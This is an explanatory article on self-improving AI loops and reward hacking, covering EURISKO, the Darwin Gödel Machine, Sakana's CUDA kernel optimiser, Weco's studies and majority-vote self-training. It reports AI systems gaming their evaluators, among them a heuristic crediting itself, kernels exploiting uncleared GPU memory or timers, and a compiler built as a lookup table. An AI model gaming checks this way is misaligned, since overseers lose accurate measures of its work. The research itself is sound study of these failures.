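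One of the first heuristics EURISKO created, H59, quickly reached a Worth of 999. Lenat's team examined it with some excitement but at first could not see what made it so good. After monitoring it closely, they found that H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program produced a highly rated conjecture.

This kind of trick was hard to prevent because the heuristics had full access to EURISKO's code, including any safeguard the team might add. Lenat eventually set aside a small "meta-level" of code that the rest of the program could not modify. H59 and agent 114 both raised their scores by altering a record that the scores depended on, without getting better at their tasks.

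Another of EURISKO's exploits counts as a success. Lenat used the program to design fleets for a space-combat wargame, and they won national tournaments in 1981 and 1982. Many of the designs relied on loopholes in the rules. For example, a hit on a ship's crew cut their number to the next lower power of ten, so EURISKO gave ships that needed 99 people a crew of 101. The first hit left 100 and had no effect. Lenat points out that the aim was to win the tournament, not to learn about real naval warfare. The proxy score and the target were therefore the same. The same designs would have been a specification failure if a navy had wanted to build the fleet.

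### Why a high score can be a poor guide to descendants

DGM's benchmark has a second gap, even without tampering. DGM favours high-scoring agents as parents, on the assumption that better coding agents will also be better at improving their own code. Even if the benchmark measures coding ability perfectly, it may be a poor guide to which agents will have good descendants.

In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption. They compared the scores that guide DGM and a similar system, the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA), with the agents' long-term success at producing better agents. The correlations were weak, between 0.27 and 0.44 on SWE-bench and Polyglot.

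Their alternative borrows the idea of a clade from biology, where it means an ancestor together with all its descendants. They define an agent's *clade-metaproductivity* (CMP) as the expected performance of the best agent in its clade by the end of the search:

CMP(a) = E[ max U(a′) ], where a′ ranges over the clade of a

U is performance on the benchmark tasks. Nobody can know this value while the search is still running, so the Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM) estimates it by pooling all the test results in the clade so far and taking the share of passes. An invented example shows the difference this makes:

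| Agent | Its own tests passed | Its two children's tests passed | Whole clade |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 and 3 of 10 | 12 of 30 (40%) |
| B | 4 of 10 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 | 17 of 30 (57%) |

DGM's formula would make A a parent nearly three times as often as B, although both of A's children are worse than A and both of B's are better than B. HGM would favour B, but its choice is partly random. It draws a value for each agent from a distribution based on the passes and failures in that agent's clade, then modifies the agent with the highest draw. An agent whose clade has few results has a wide distribution, so it still has a chance of being chosen.

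HGM also allocates its tests differently. DGM immediately runs each new agent on a whole batch of tasks, even if the agent fails the first nine. HGM runs one task at a time and decides after each whether to test an existing agent again or create a new one.

The definition concerns the best agent in a clade, but the estimate is a pooled average, so the two do not quite match. HGM reduces the mismatch by testing promising agents more often, which gives them more weight in the average. The estimate's correlation with long-term success was 0.78 on one benchmark and 0.63 on the other, well above that of the agents' own scores.

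Wang and colleagues also prove that anyone who knew the true CMP values could reproduce the decisions of Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, provided that only the final agent matters, tests are repeatable, proofs use no resources and every self-modification uses the same amount. The theorem gives a reason for choosing CMP, but it does not guarantee anything about the estimate.

HGM's gain in accuracy was modest. Its best agent solved 56.7 percent of the 60 SWE-bench tasks in this comparison, while the two earlier systems solved 50.0 and 53.3 percent, a lead of four and two tasks. The saving in computing time was more impressive, as HGM used 2.38 times fewer processor hours. With a larger model, one of its agents also matched the best officially checked agents designed by people on a different set of SWE-bench tasks.

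CMP would not have helped with the missing markers. Agent 114's children would have inherited its code, so they too could have scored well without using tools honestly, and the whole clade would have looked promising.

A more recent experiment raises the question of how much these loops need benchmark scores. In *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026) built a loop called ELITE that writes several improvements to the same parent, inspects the resulting programs and combines the compatible ideas into one descendant. Ordinary code checks that the descendant runs, but no candidate attempts a benchmark task until the process is over. On 60 tasks from the harder SWE-bench Pro, ELITE raised the starting agent's score from 60.0 to 85.6 percent. DGM reached 86.7 percent, and HGM solved one more task than DGM to reach 88.3 percent.

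This suggests that, with a recent model, much of the gain comes from the quality of the proposed changes and rather little from selecting on scores. A loop without scores can't learn to game them, but it also can't detect changes that run properly yet make the agent worse, like the six that PROCTOR had to revert.

### Making the improvement procedure editable

DGM can rewrite its coding agent, but the procedure that tells the agent what to improve is fixed. The diagnosing model follows instructions that people wrote for coding. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removes this restriction. A hyperagent is a single program that contains a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which modifies the program. The meta agent can also edit its own code, so a round may change how later rounds look for improvements.

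On Polyglot, this made little difference. The new system improved about as much as the original DGM had. It did better outside coding. One task was to predict whether a conference had accepted a research paper, and another was to write reward functions that train a simulated four-legged robot. Each figure in the table is the median test score over five runs:

| System | Paper review | Robot rewards |
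|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Original DGM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DGM with instructions rewritten by hand for each task | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |

The hyperagents clearly beat the original DGM, but their lead over the version customised by human engineers is not statistically significant. They matched that version without needing the customisation. The starting agent's score of zero on paper review is also misleading, because the agent did not produce its answers in the required format. Part of the later gain came from learning that format.

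The paper also directly tests DGM's assumption that its agents get better at making improvements. The researchers took agents from earlier runs on paper review and robot rewards, froze their meta agents, and gave each one 50 attempts to improve a task agent in a new field, the grading of solutions to mathematical olympiad problems. Agents from the hand-adapted DGM produced almost no improvement, while hyperagents produced a substantial one. Nearly all of the benefit came from the transferred meta agent, which had developed general methods such as keeping a persistent memory and tracking performance across versions.

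DGM's assumption may still hold within coding. When Zhang and colleagues had the unmodified starting agent make all the changes, the SWE-bench score reached 39.0 percent, compared with 50.0 percent when the agents modified themselves. The agents seem to have become better at making improvements, but mainly to coding agents.

In the main experiments, the hyperagents still cannot edit the evaluation procedure, the rule for choosing parents or the underlying model, much as Lenat's program could not edit its protected code. In a preliminary experiment, the researchers also let the system improve the rule for choosing parents.

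## Program optimisers whose speed gains vanish on realistic tests

Other loops rewrite ordinary programs to make them run faster, and many work on GPU kernels. A kernel is a small program that runs on a graphics chip and carries out one operation in a neural network, such as multiplying two matrices. AI companies run the same kernels over and over, so even a small speedup saves money, but few engineers can write fast ones.

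Kernels are also easy to score automatically. The designers supply a reference program that performs the same operation. The harness gives the reference and the new kernel the same random inputs and checks that their outputs agree within a small tolerance, which allows for rounding differences. It then times both and divides the reference's time by the kernel's to get the speed-up, so a speed-up of 2 means the kernel takes half as long. The gate can reject any kernel with wrong output and keep the fastest of the rest. Chen and colleagues place running code against tests just below proof checkers in their ranking of evaluators, so this looks like a safe setting for a loop.

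Most of this work uses KernelBench, a set of 250 tasks that Ouyang and colleagues published in 2025. It contains 100 single operations, 100 short sequences of operations and 50 whole networks. The reference programs use PyTorch, a library for building neural networks.

### How a kernel can pass both checks

One KernelBench task includes softmax, a function that turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1:

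softmax(x)ᵢ = e^(xᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(xⱼ)

Softmax applied to a single number always gives 1, because e^x / e^x = 1. The task starts with a compute-heavy 3D convolution, averages the output channels into one, adds a constant and then applies softmax across that one channel. The remaining steps turn the 1 into another fixed number, so the convolution has no effect on the answer.

*Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025) includes a machine-written kernel that ran 123.6 times as fast as the reference by outputting a fixed number. The convolution is still in the code, but its result never reaches the output, so the compiler can leave it out. More correctness tests would not help, because the fixed number is the right answer for every input. The fault is in the task, which nobody would want to compute.

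Another of their examples multiplies a diagonal matrix (one with zeros everywhere off the diagonal) by an ordinary matrix. The reference code builds the whole diagonal matrix, zeros included, and performs a full matrix multiplication, which takes a billion multiplications for 1,000 by 1,000 matrices. The machine-written kernel scales each row instead, which takes a million, and ran 51 times as fast. A programmer could get most of that gain by changing one line of the PyTorch code.

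The published code for this kernel also seems to contain a bug. The code processes columns in blocks of 128. If the matrix's width is not a multiple of 128, the surplus threads write zeros past the end of a row, which can overwrite results at the start of the next one. KernelBench tests each task with only one input size, so it can miss this kind of bug.

The tolerance can also hide errors. Softmax over 10,000 numbers produces outputs that average 0.0001. If the tolerance is 0.01, a kernel that returns only zeros will usually pass.

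Wafer's *Case Study* (2026) describes a kernel that the startup's own agent wrote, with an apparent 104.89x speed-up. The kernel was reading meaningless data from memory, but it passed Wafer's checks until the team added a test of whether it behaves the same way each time.

### The AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025 the Tokyo startup Sakana AI announced a loop for writing kernels in CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform for its chips. According to *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025), a language model first translates the PyTorch reference into a working kernel. In each later round, several models together propose four new versions. Their prompts include up to five earlier kernels that passed the correctness check, ordered from slowest to fastest so that the models can infer what made the later ones faster. The harness tests and times the new versions, and those that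 pass can appear in later prompts. Optimising one kernel took less than two hours and cost about $15.

Sakana announced kernels 10 to 100 times as fast as PyTorch's, as quoted in the newsletter Import AI (2025). On Sakana's page for its kernel archive, Lange, Prasad and colleagues reported speed-ups of 381 times for one operation and 147 times for another, but a median of 1.34 times over all 250 tasks. This large gap should have raised suspicion, because engineers had already spent years optimising PyTorch's common operations.

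Outsiders found the problem within days. TechCrunch's report, *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model training*, describes a user of the social network X who measured a threefold slowdown instead of a speed-up. Another user, main_horse, helped show that the loop had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code that let some kernels avoid the correctness check.

Such an exploit can take advantage of the fact that graphics chips do not clear memory between uses. If the harness computes the reference answer and then frees the memory that held it, a kernel that allocates memory and writes nothing may receive the same block, with the right answer still in it. The kernel would then pass the comparison and finish almost instantly.

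Sakana acknowledged the exploit and tightened the harness. It said in a public statement that the exploit had worked "in a number of cases", as quoted in Hackster's *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), while the revised report has "in a small percentage of cases". Its chief executive, David Ha, told Nikkei Asia that preliminary results pointed to a real gain of 10 to 100 percent (a speed-up of 1.1 to 2 times), according to Techmeme's summary of the interview.

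The correction dealt with the harness but not the tasks. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, had already identified about 40 flawed KernelBench tasks. Lange, Prasad and colleagues kept the full set to compare their results with earlier ones. Their revised report still highlights speed-ups of at least 50 times for diagonal matrix multiplication and for fused 3D convolutions. Seven months later, Sakana's follow-up paper used one operation of each kind as its two examples of fake speed-ups.

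### A harder benchmark

In the follow-up, Lange, Sun and colleagues ran an improved version of the loop on the 200 simpler KernelBench tasks and got an average speed-up of 3.13. When they removed the nearly 90 tasks they considered contaminated, the average fell to 1.49. Their filter was strict, and it removed most of these tasks only because a language model judged the reference inefficient. Some of the lost gains may therefore have been legitimate, but the average clearly depended on tasks that are poor measures of skill at writing kernels.

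Their replacement, robust-kbench, tests each kernel with several input sizes and starting states, and times it in more than one way. It also covers the backward pass, which calculates how to adjust a network's weights during training. The loop still produced faster kernels on these tasks, with speed-ups of up to 2.5 times on the forward pass and smaller ones on the backward pass. The kernels for two simple operations lost some of their advantage on input sizes the loop had not used, while the kernel for a larger network block kept its advantage.

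Optimisers can still cheat when tests improve. *We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat. KernelGuard* (2026) reports on three public competitions to write kernels for AMD chips, in which the contestants could read the evaluation code. Some submissions manipulated the timer, and others reported speeds that the hardware cannot physically reach. After the organisers added a filter, the share of submissions recognised as hacks fell from 3.45 to 0.37 percent, though these figures exclude any hacks that went unnoticed.

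### Visible gains without real ones

A bad task or a faulty harness can explain Sakana's largest numbers. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* examines the more general problem of kernels that are correct and fast on their own tests but useless in the programs that need them. Researchers at Weco AI, which builds research agents, produced the study and later reprinted it in full as an appendix to *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), a paper on larger programs.

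The agents worked on 43 kernel tasks, including activation functions, normalisation layers and attention. They could see a public score, which measured the speed-up of each kernel running alone. The researchers then used each kernel to train a complete network and measured whether training ran faster. They counted an optimisation as reward hacking if the public speed-up exceeded 1 but the training speed-up did not, or if the kernel failed during training.

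Ten more problems came from ALE-Bench, a set of programming-contest tasks such as scheduling and packing. These tasks rarely have a known best answer, so programs are scored on the quality of their solutions. For these problems, the public score came from a few test cases and the real score from the full hidden set.

Each agent had 100 steps per task. At every step it proposed changes, ran the public test and used the result to decide which version to develop further. The researchers repeated each combination of model, configuration and task three times. Without any countermeasure, the hacking rates were:

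| Model | KernelBench | ALE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 43.3% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 70.5% | 55.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84.0% | 33.3% |

The differences between models in the last column are uncertain because there were only ten ALE-Bench tasks. Across all five configurations, four of which asked the agent to criticise its own work, 73.8 percent of the KernelBench optimisations and 46.8 percent of the ALE-Bench ones showed a gain on the public tests but not on realistic ones.

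The longer the agents worked on KernelBench, the more the share of tasks with a public gain exceeded the share with a real gain: by 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps and by 57.8 after 100. This difference can be smaller than the hacking rate, because a task that improves only on the real test offsets one that improves only on the public test. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the early steps capture most of the legitimate gains and that later search increasingly selects exploits.

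Some of the kernels exploited the test. The paper's examples include lowering the numerical precision of the whole program and switching off gradients. A kernel without gradients can produce correct outputs in an isolated test, but a network needs gradients to learn.

But the definition also covers honest work. Suppose an operation takes 2 percent of the training time and a new kernel doubles its speed. Training time falls by only 1 percent, which measurement noise can easily hide. The study would then count a correct, faster kernel as hacking. On ALE-Bench, tuning a program too closely to a few test cases may be ordinary overfitting. The rates therefore measure how often the public score was misleading, not just how often an agent found a trick.

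### The same test on larger programs

*SpecBench* applies the same method to 30 larger projects, from a small parser to an operating system kernel. The visible tests check features one at a time, and the hidden tests combine them. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups separately, while a hidden test uses all three in one query. Every model could pass nearly all the visible tests, but results on the hidden tests were much worse, and the gap tended to widen as projects grew. The 90th percentile of the gap rose by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in code, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation between runs.

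In the most blatant case, an agent asked to write a compiler produced a 2,900-line lookup table of the test inputs. Most failures were less dramatic. Agents often built features that worked separately but did not share information.

A missing kind of test can produce a gap between visible and hidden pass rates without anyone gaming the visible tests, although SpecBench treats any such gap as a sign of gaming. One of its case studies tested a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had built under human supervision, without exposure to SpecBench. The compiler passed 97.8 percent of the visible tests and 83.3 percent of the hidden ones. Most of the difference came from invalid programs that a compiler should reject. The suite that guided its development contained only valid programs, so nobody had checked whether it rejected invalid ones.

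Stronger models had smaller gaps on SpecBench, but none eliminated them. The problem also appears with newer models. In *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* (2026), several models tried to speed up the training of a small image classifier. Anthropic's Fable did best, but its measured times were partly due to changes that amounted to reward hacking. Without those changes, its best run improved on the previous record by 7.6 percent.

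### Asking the agents to criticise their own work

If an exploit is visible in the code, the model that wrote it might recognise it. The Weco researchers tested this idea with a procedure they call retrospection. The model reads the history of its search, including the code changes and public scores, and judges whether it is exploiting the test. If it suspects that it is, a warning goes into the prompts for later steps.

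Three of the configurations triggered this review at random after a step, with a probability of 10, 15 or 20 percent. A fourth triggered it whenever the public score reached a new best. The table shows hacking rates averaged over the three models.

| When the agent reviewed its work | KernelBench | ALE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| After 10% of steps | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| After 15% of steps | 61.5% | 42.7% |
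| After 20% of steps | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After each new best score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

The drop at 15 percent is hard to explain, since reviewing slightly less or slightly more often produced no drop for the kernels. Zhao and colleagues describe a narrow range in which the method works, but the result could also be due to chance. Reviewing after each new best score makes more sense, because that is when a new exploit would appear. It gave the lowest rate on KernelBench but by far the highest on ALE-Bench.

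Reviewers may catch some kinds of exploit more easily than others. They can notice a line that switches off gradients, but a program that fits a few test cases too closely may look like careful tuning. In either case, the review did not change the selection rule, so the loop still chose candidates by their public scores. The model still had no access to the hidden results.

### Selecting agents on a score they cannot see

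Weco's AIDE² changes the selection rule. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, describe a system with two nested loops. In the inner loop, a research agent improves a program while watching a visible score. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent's code. The outer loop grades each new version a by the hidden scores of the solutions it returns:

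g(a) = (1/T) Σ hiddenₜ(x̂ₜ)

Here T is the number of tasks and x̂ₜ is the solution the agent chose to return for task t. AIDE² keeps a rewrite only if g rises. Suppose agent A's solutions average 0.9 on the visible score and 0.6 on the hidden one, while agent B's average 0.8 and 0.7. Selecting on the visible score would keep A, but AIDE² would keep B. Every version has the same budget for each task, so no version can raise g by using more.

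Over eight days, the outer loop tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for an agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years. Two further runs accepted two and four rewrites. The final agent, AIDE85, named after the step that produced it, also did well on benchmarks not used in selection. On a weather-forecasting task, for example, it improved the program's skill score by 0.793, compared with 0.262 for the starting agent and 0.404 for the human-engineered one.

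The most important changes in AIDE85 were to how it searches. The starting agent always built on its highest-scoring solution, while AIDE85 maintains several approaches and every five steps tries a different one on the best solution so far. It also reads a short summary of earlier attempts instead of the full history.

To measure reward hacking, the researchers gave the agents KernelBench tasks, which had not been used in selection. They compared each kernel's speed-up in isolation with its speed-up when used in training one of three kinds of network. The hacking rate was 55 percent for the starting agent, 39 percent for both the human-engineered agent and a version from the middle of the run, and 32 percent for AIDE85. The starting agent, the human-engineered agent and AIDE85 ranked in the same order in Weco's figures before revision, which Noqta (2026) reported as 63, 42 and 34 percent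 respectively.

The test covered 38 kernel-network pairs, so the rates correspond to 21 hacked pairs for the starting agent, 12 for AIDE85 and 15 for the human-engineered agent. The fall from 21 to 12 is substantial, but the difference of three pairs between AIDE85 and the human-engineered agent is weak evidence that AIDE85 is less prone to hacking, especially if some pairs share a kernel.

The cause of the fall is also unclear. Noqta credited the separation of visible and hidden scores, and three defences the loop had built for itself. The separation is a plausible cause, since an agent gets a poor grade if its solutions only look good, but the experiment has no comparison run that selects on the visible score. One defence is an instruction reminding the model that a hidden test will score its solution, another prompts the model for new code when it returns almost nothing, and the third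 penalises suspiciously high scores. When Srikanth and colleagues replayed the third rule on the benchmark runs, it never changed which solution the agent chose.

The loop also repaired a fault in the evaluation. One task's hidden scoring script crashed on all its test cases if a single case failed, and AIDE85 added a patch that stopped this. Srikanth and colleagues remark that the system repaired the broken evaluation instead of exploiting it. But the repair probably raised the agent's own grade, because the crash had denied it credit for the cases it solved. The repair is therefore weak evidence of what the loop would do with a fault that worked in its favour. The patch also shows that the agent's code could affect the scoring of a test it could not see, much as the Darwin Gödel Machine's agent 114 could delete the markers its evaluator relied on.

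### The remaining 32 percent

Selection on a hidden grade changes which agents survive, but not what an agent sees while it works. AIDE85 still optimises each kernel for its speed in isolation, without feedback on whether the kernel will help in training. An agent can become better at avoiding fragile solutions in general and still return a kernel that fails in a setting it has never tested.

Some of the 12 remaining cases may be harmless. A kernel counts as hacked if its isolated speed-up exceeds 1.02 and less than half of that speed-up remains in training, or if it crashes there. A sound kernel for an operation that takes up little of the training time could also be counted as hacked.

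The 32 percent rate may also understate the problem in longer runs, because the agents had only 20 steps for each kernel. In the earlier study, the gap between visible and real success more than doubled between step 10 and step 100, so giving AIDE85 more steps might well raise the rate.

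## Models trained on their own majority answers

Language models often learn mathematics through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model attempts a problem, code compares its final answer with the correct one, and training makes successful attempts more likely. A kernel optimiser can similarly compare each result with a reference program. RLVR needs a correct answer for every problem, but these answers take a lot of work to obtain for hard problems and are unavailable for unsolved ones.

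A model can produce its own answer key for training. It attempts each problem many times, and the training program treats the most common answer as correct. The target is still correct answers, but the proxy score measures agreement with the majority. Every training step changes the model's weights, and no gate checks whether the step made the model worse.

### One training step with eight attempts

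Suppose a model attempts a problem eight times and the correct answer is 12. Each attempt earns a reward of 1 if it matches the most common answer and 0 if it doesn't. In a simple version of the method, the program then subtracts the average reward of the eight attempts. Attempts with a positive result become more likely, and those with a negative result become less likely. This invented example shows the result for each attempt, alongside what training on the true answer would give:

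| Majority | Answer | Attempts | Result from the vote | Result from the true answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 12 (correct) | 5 | +0.375 | +0.375 |
| Right | 10 | 2 | −0.625 | −0.625 |
| Right | 15 | 1 | −0.625 | −0.625 |
| Wrong | 12 (correct) | 2 | −0.625 | +0.75 |
| Wrong | 10 | 5 | +0.375 | −0.25 |
| Wrong | 15 | 1 | −0.625 | −0.25 |

The vote works exactly as well as an answer key when the majority is right, but when the majority is wrong, the update strengthens the wrong answer and weakens the correct one. The average reward is 0.625 in both cases, so someone reading the loop's own log can't tell them apart.

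He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, work out what happens when such steps repeat. Let p be the probability that the model gives the majority answer, and let β set how strongly training resists moving away from the current model. Training fully against one fixed vote would change p to

p′ = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

This multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). If that factor were 2, an answer with a probability of 0.5 would rise to 0.67, then 0.80, then 0.89 over three steps. A real training step makes only part of this change, but as long as the majority answer stays the same and each step raises its probability, that probability still approaches 1, whether or not the answer is correct.

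The method therefore depends on the majority usually being right. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the standard argument. If each of N attempts is independently correct with probability p > 0.5, the chance of a correct majority is

P = Σ C(N, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k that makes a majority

If each independent attempt has a 60 percent chance of being correct, the majority of five attempts is correct 68 percent of the time, and this figure approaches 100 percent as the number of attempts grows. In mathematics, the correct answer can win with less than half the votes because wrong answers often differ from one another. But on a problem where the model usually makes the same mistake, more attempts make a wrong majority more likely.

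### Rising reward, falling accuracy

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, tested how far a model can be trained on its own majority answers. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model, on 16 problems per step with 32 attempts at each. They did this with three sets of problems and compared each run with one trained on the true answers. The test problems came from competitions that were not in the training data.

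Training on majority answers essentially matched the best results of training on true answers on two of the sets, MATH (12,000 problems) and older papers from AIME, an American school competition (919 problems). On all three sets, peak accuracy was about double the original model's.

The third set, DAPO, has 17,398 harder problems. In the run on this set, the reward and the accuracy on test problems both rise at first, and accuracy keeps pace with the run that used true answers. Accuracy peaks somewhere between steps 400 and 600, at about 75 percent of the level that the other run eventually reached. The reward then jumps to nearly its maximum while accuracy collapses.

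After 1,200 steps, the model answered every problem with 1, surrounded by incoherent text. If all 32 attempts end in 1, they all match the majority and earn the full reward. Giving the same answer to everything is therefore optimal under this score, and easier to learn than mathematics. The reward also depends only on the final answer, so it did nothing to keep the reasoning coherent.

The larger Qwen3-14B-Base also collapsed on DAPO. MATH was safer, but the 7B model's performance still collapsed there when training continued for more than two passes through the data.

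### Does every run collapse?

He and colleagues tested whether better settings would prevent the collapse. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with five kinds of self-generated reward and varied four settings, including the number of attempts per problem. In nearly every configuration, the model improved and then got worse. With majority voting, even the most stable settings only delayed the collapse to about 1,000 steps.

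The other rewards measured the model's confidence instead of agreement among its answers. Rewarding the total probability of an answer produced very short answers, because each additional word lowers that probability. Rewarding low average uncertainty produced repetition, because a repeated phrase is easy to predict.

With 600 steps in every run, training on 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, but training on 512 or more led to reward hacking. This is encouraging for *TTRL* (2025), which applies the majority reward to a test's own unlabelled questions, because such sets are usually small.

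Sharpening each problem separately can't explain this pattern, or why the model gives the same answer to everything. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, proposes that the problems interact through shared weights. In Ding's simplified model, each of N problems has two possible answers, and zᵢ measures how strongly the model leans towards one of them on problem i. Part of the lean is specific to the problem and part is common to all of them. On average, it changes at the rate

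dzᵢ/dt = (η/N)·F(zᵢ) + ηλ²·⟨F⟩

Here F is the push from the vote, ⟨F⟩ is its average over all problems, η is the step size and λ is the strength of the shared part. The first term shrinks as N grows, because each problem gets a smaller share of the training, but the second does not. While the model still has no firm answer to most problems, a slight common preference for one answer produces more votes for that answer, which strengthens the preference. With few problems, the model reaches a firm answer to each one before the common preference grows much, but with many, the preference has time to become dominant.

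Ding tested the idea on a small network similar to a language model. Removing the shared direction prevented collapse entirely, and restoring it brought the collapse back. This supports the mechanism, but the theory is not yet useful for predicting collapse, because its forecasts of which runs would collapse were right no more often than always predicting collapse.

A small training set does not guarantee safety either. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a 1.5-billion-parameter model adapting to the 30 problems of AIME 2025. Almost all of its majority answers were wrong from the start, and agreement approached 100 percent while accuracy fell to zero. This is the wrong-majority case from the table repeated across a whole test, and it can occur without any interaction between problems.

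### Why wrong votes can still teach something

He et al. also found a result that seems to contradict this. They trained a model on 32 problems chosen so that nearly all of its initial majority answers were wrong. The model became more certain of those wrong answers, yet it improved on other competition problems.

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) argue in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that a wrong vote does little harm by itself, because each training step adds together the updates from many problems and applies the sum to the same weights. They estimate that a problem's own update accounts for less than 1 percent of the change in the model's output on that problem. The harm depends on whether many wrong votes push the weights in the same direction.

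The study compared the direction of the update from majority votes with that of the update from true answers, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. After correcting for sampling noise, the figure was about 1 on all five models. Flipping 20 percent of the true rewards at random left the direction unchanged. Flipping the same share according to response length reduced the figure to 0.29, and when 31 percent were flipped this way, the update pointed slightly away from the correct direction.

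In one training run, a model trained on its own majority answers also corrected mistakes on problems outside the training set. Of 134 hard test problems, 66 initially had a wrong majority answer, and 13 of these had a correct one after 20 steps. On the full test of 500 problems, the accuracy of the majority answer rose from 74.7 to 77.2 percent when the model was trained with votes, and to 84.5 percent when it was trained with true answers. The accuracy of single attempts improved by nearly as much with votes as with true answers (23.7 and 26.2 points), so voting mainly taught the model to give its majority answer more reliably.

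This is the best case for the method so far, but it covers only the early part of training. Twenty steps of 256 problems come to about 5,100, whereas the model that collapsed on DAPO had trained on at least 6,400 by the time its accuracy peaked. The two accounts are also compatible, because votes are useful while the model's mistakes differ from problem to problem, and a habit of answering 1 repeats the same mistake across problems.

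### R-Zero: a model that also writes the questions

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, removed the supplied problems as well. They start with two copies of one model. The Challenger writes mathematics questions, and the Solver answers them. If a fraction p̂ of the Solver's answers match its most common answer, the Challenger earns

r = 1 − 2·|p̂ − ½|

minus a penalty for questions that resemble others in the same batch. The reward is highest when half of the answers agree, which should indicate a question at the edge of the Solver's ability. In each iteration the Challenger writes 8,000 questions and the Solver answers each one ten times. The Solver then trains on the questions where three to seven answers agreed, with its own majority answer as the key.

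Three iterations, each training the Solver for 15 steps, raised the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics benchmarks by 6.49 points. The researchers checked the quality of the self-made labels against reference answers from stronger models, GPT-4o in one check and Gemini in another.

| Solver's training step | Labels correct (GPT-4o) | Labels correct (Gemini) | Mathematics score |
|---|---|---|---|
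| 15 | 79.0% | 71.0% | 48.06 |
| 30 | 69.0% | 56.2% | 48.44 |
| 45 | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.12 |
| 60 | not measured | 42.2% | 46.52 |

The two checks disagree by 8 to 14 points, so the exact values are uncertain, but both show a steep decline. The Challenger's reward encourages this decline because, as the Solver improves, the Challenger has to write harder questions to keep the answers divided, and votes on harder questions are less reliable. An ambiguous question can also divide the answers and earn the same reward as a difficult one.

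The evidence is mixed on whether bad labels caused the drop at step 60. The 4B model was still improving when about half of its labels were wrong, but the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, began to decline after the first iteration, when 70.6 percent of its labels were correct. Huang and colleagues suggest that training a model only on data it generates also reduces variety and amplifies the model's biases. Using separate models to write and answer the questions seems to help. When a single model did both, its score peaked after one iteration, and only 32.6 percent of its labels were correct by step 45.

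Every model size tested eventually got worse, the larger ones later. *MM-Zero* (2026), a related loop for models that also process images, was still improving after five iterations. That is a counterexample to the timing of the decline, but it doesn't rule out a later one.

### What delays or prevents the collapse

The simplest remedy is to stop training early. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1 percent of DAPO, about 170 problems with true answers, and used it to choose the stopping point. Accuracy peaked at nearly the same step across tests, so it was close to its best on the other tests at that point. Stopping early limits the loss of accuracy but does not extend the gains.

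They also tried taking the votes from the original model and keeping them fixed. The model can't then raise its reward by changing the answer key, so answering 1 to everything no longer works. Training was stable, and the model performed about as well as with updated votes. Wilson and colleagues, however, found that labels from the original model were almost as accurate as fresh ones but produced far less of the useful update, so fixed votes may be safer but slower.

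Another option is to train on easier problems. Shafayat and colleagues kept the third of DAPO on which the original model's attempts agreed most, which requires no true answers. Three passes through this subset caused no collapse, and test performance was comparable to that from training on the whole set with true answers. R-Zero does nearly the opposite by discarding questions with high agreement. On the easy subset, however, the reward soon levelled off around 0.9, which left little to learn from, and Shafayat and colleagues acknowledge that longer training might still cause a collapse.

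Providing true answers for a small share of the problems may be the most promising remedy. *TraPO* (2025) used such answers to anchor training on unlabelled problems and came close to fully supervised results with 10 percent of the labels. In *DE-Venus* (2026), the best method with 10 percent of the labels beat the fully supervised baseline on an 8-billion-parameter model. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) used true answers to suppress training on wrongly labelled problems, which substantially reduced the collapse. This is further evidence that wrong votes contribute to the collapse, but it is less useful as a remedy because anyone who had all those answers could train on them directly.

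The loop may not need an answer key when answers are easier to check than to find. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses tools to check answers before they count as the consensus, so that a common mistake does not automatically become the consensus. He and colleagues had models check their own solutions to an arithmetic puzzle that involves combining given numbers to reach a target. The accuracy of the reward dipped around step 200, apparently because the model was exploiting the checker, then recovered while true performance kept rising. But the puzzle is unusually easy to check, and one model worked with only one of the two checking prompts they tried.

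### Models that grade their own prose

Majority voting needs short answers that a program can compare. For essays or advice, a model can instead grade its own responses. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had Llama 2 70B do this and trained it to prefer the responses it had graded higher. After three rounds, it outperformed an early version of GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which a judge model compares answers. They report that its grading also improved.

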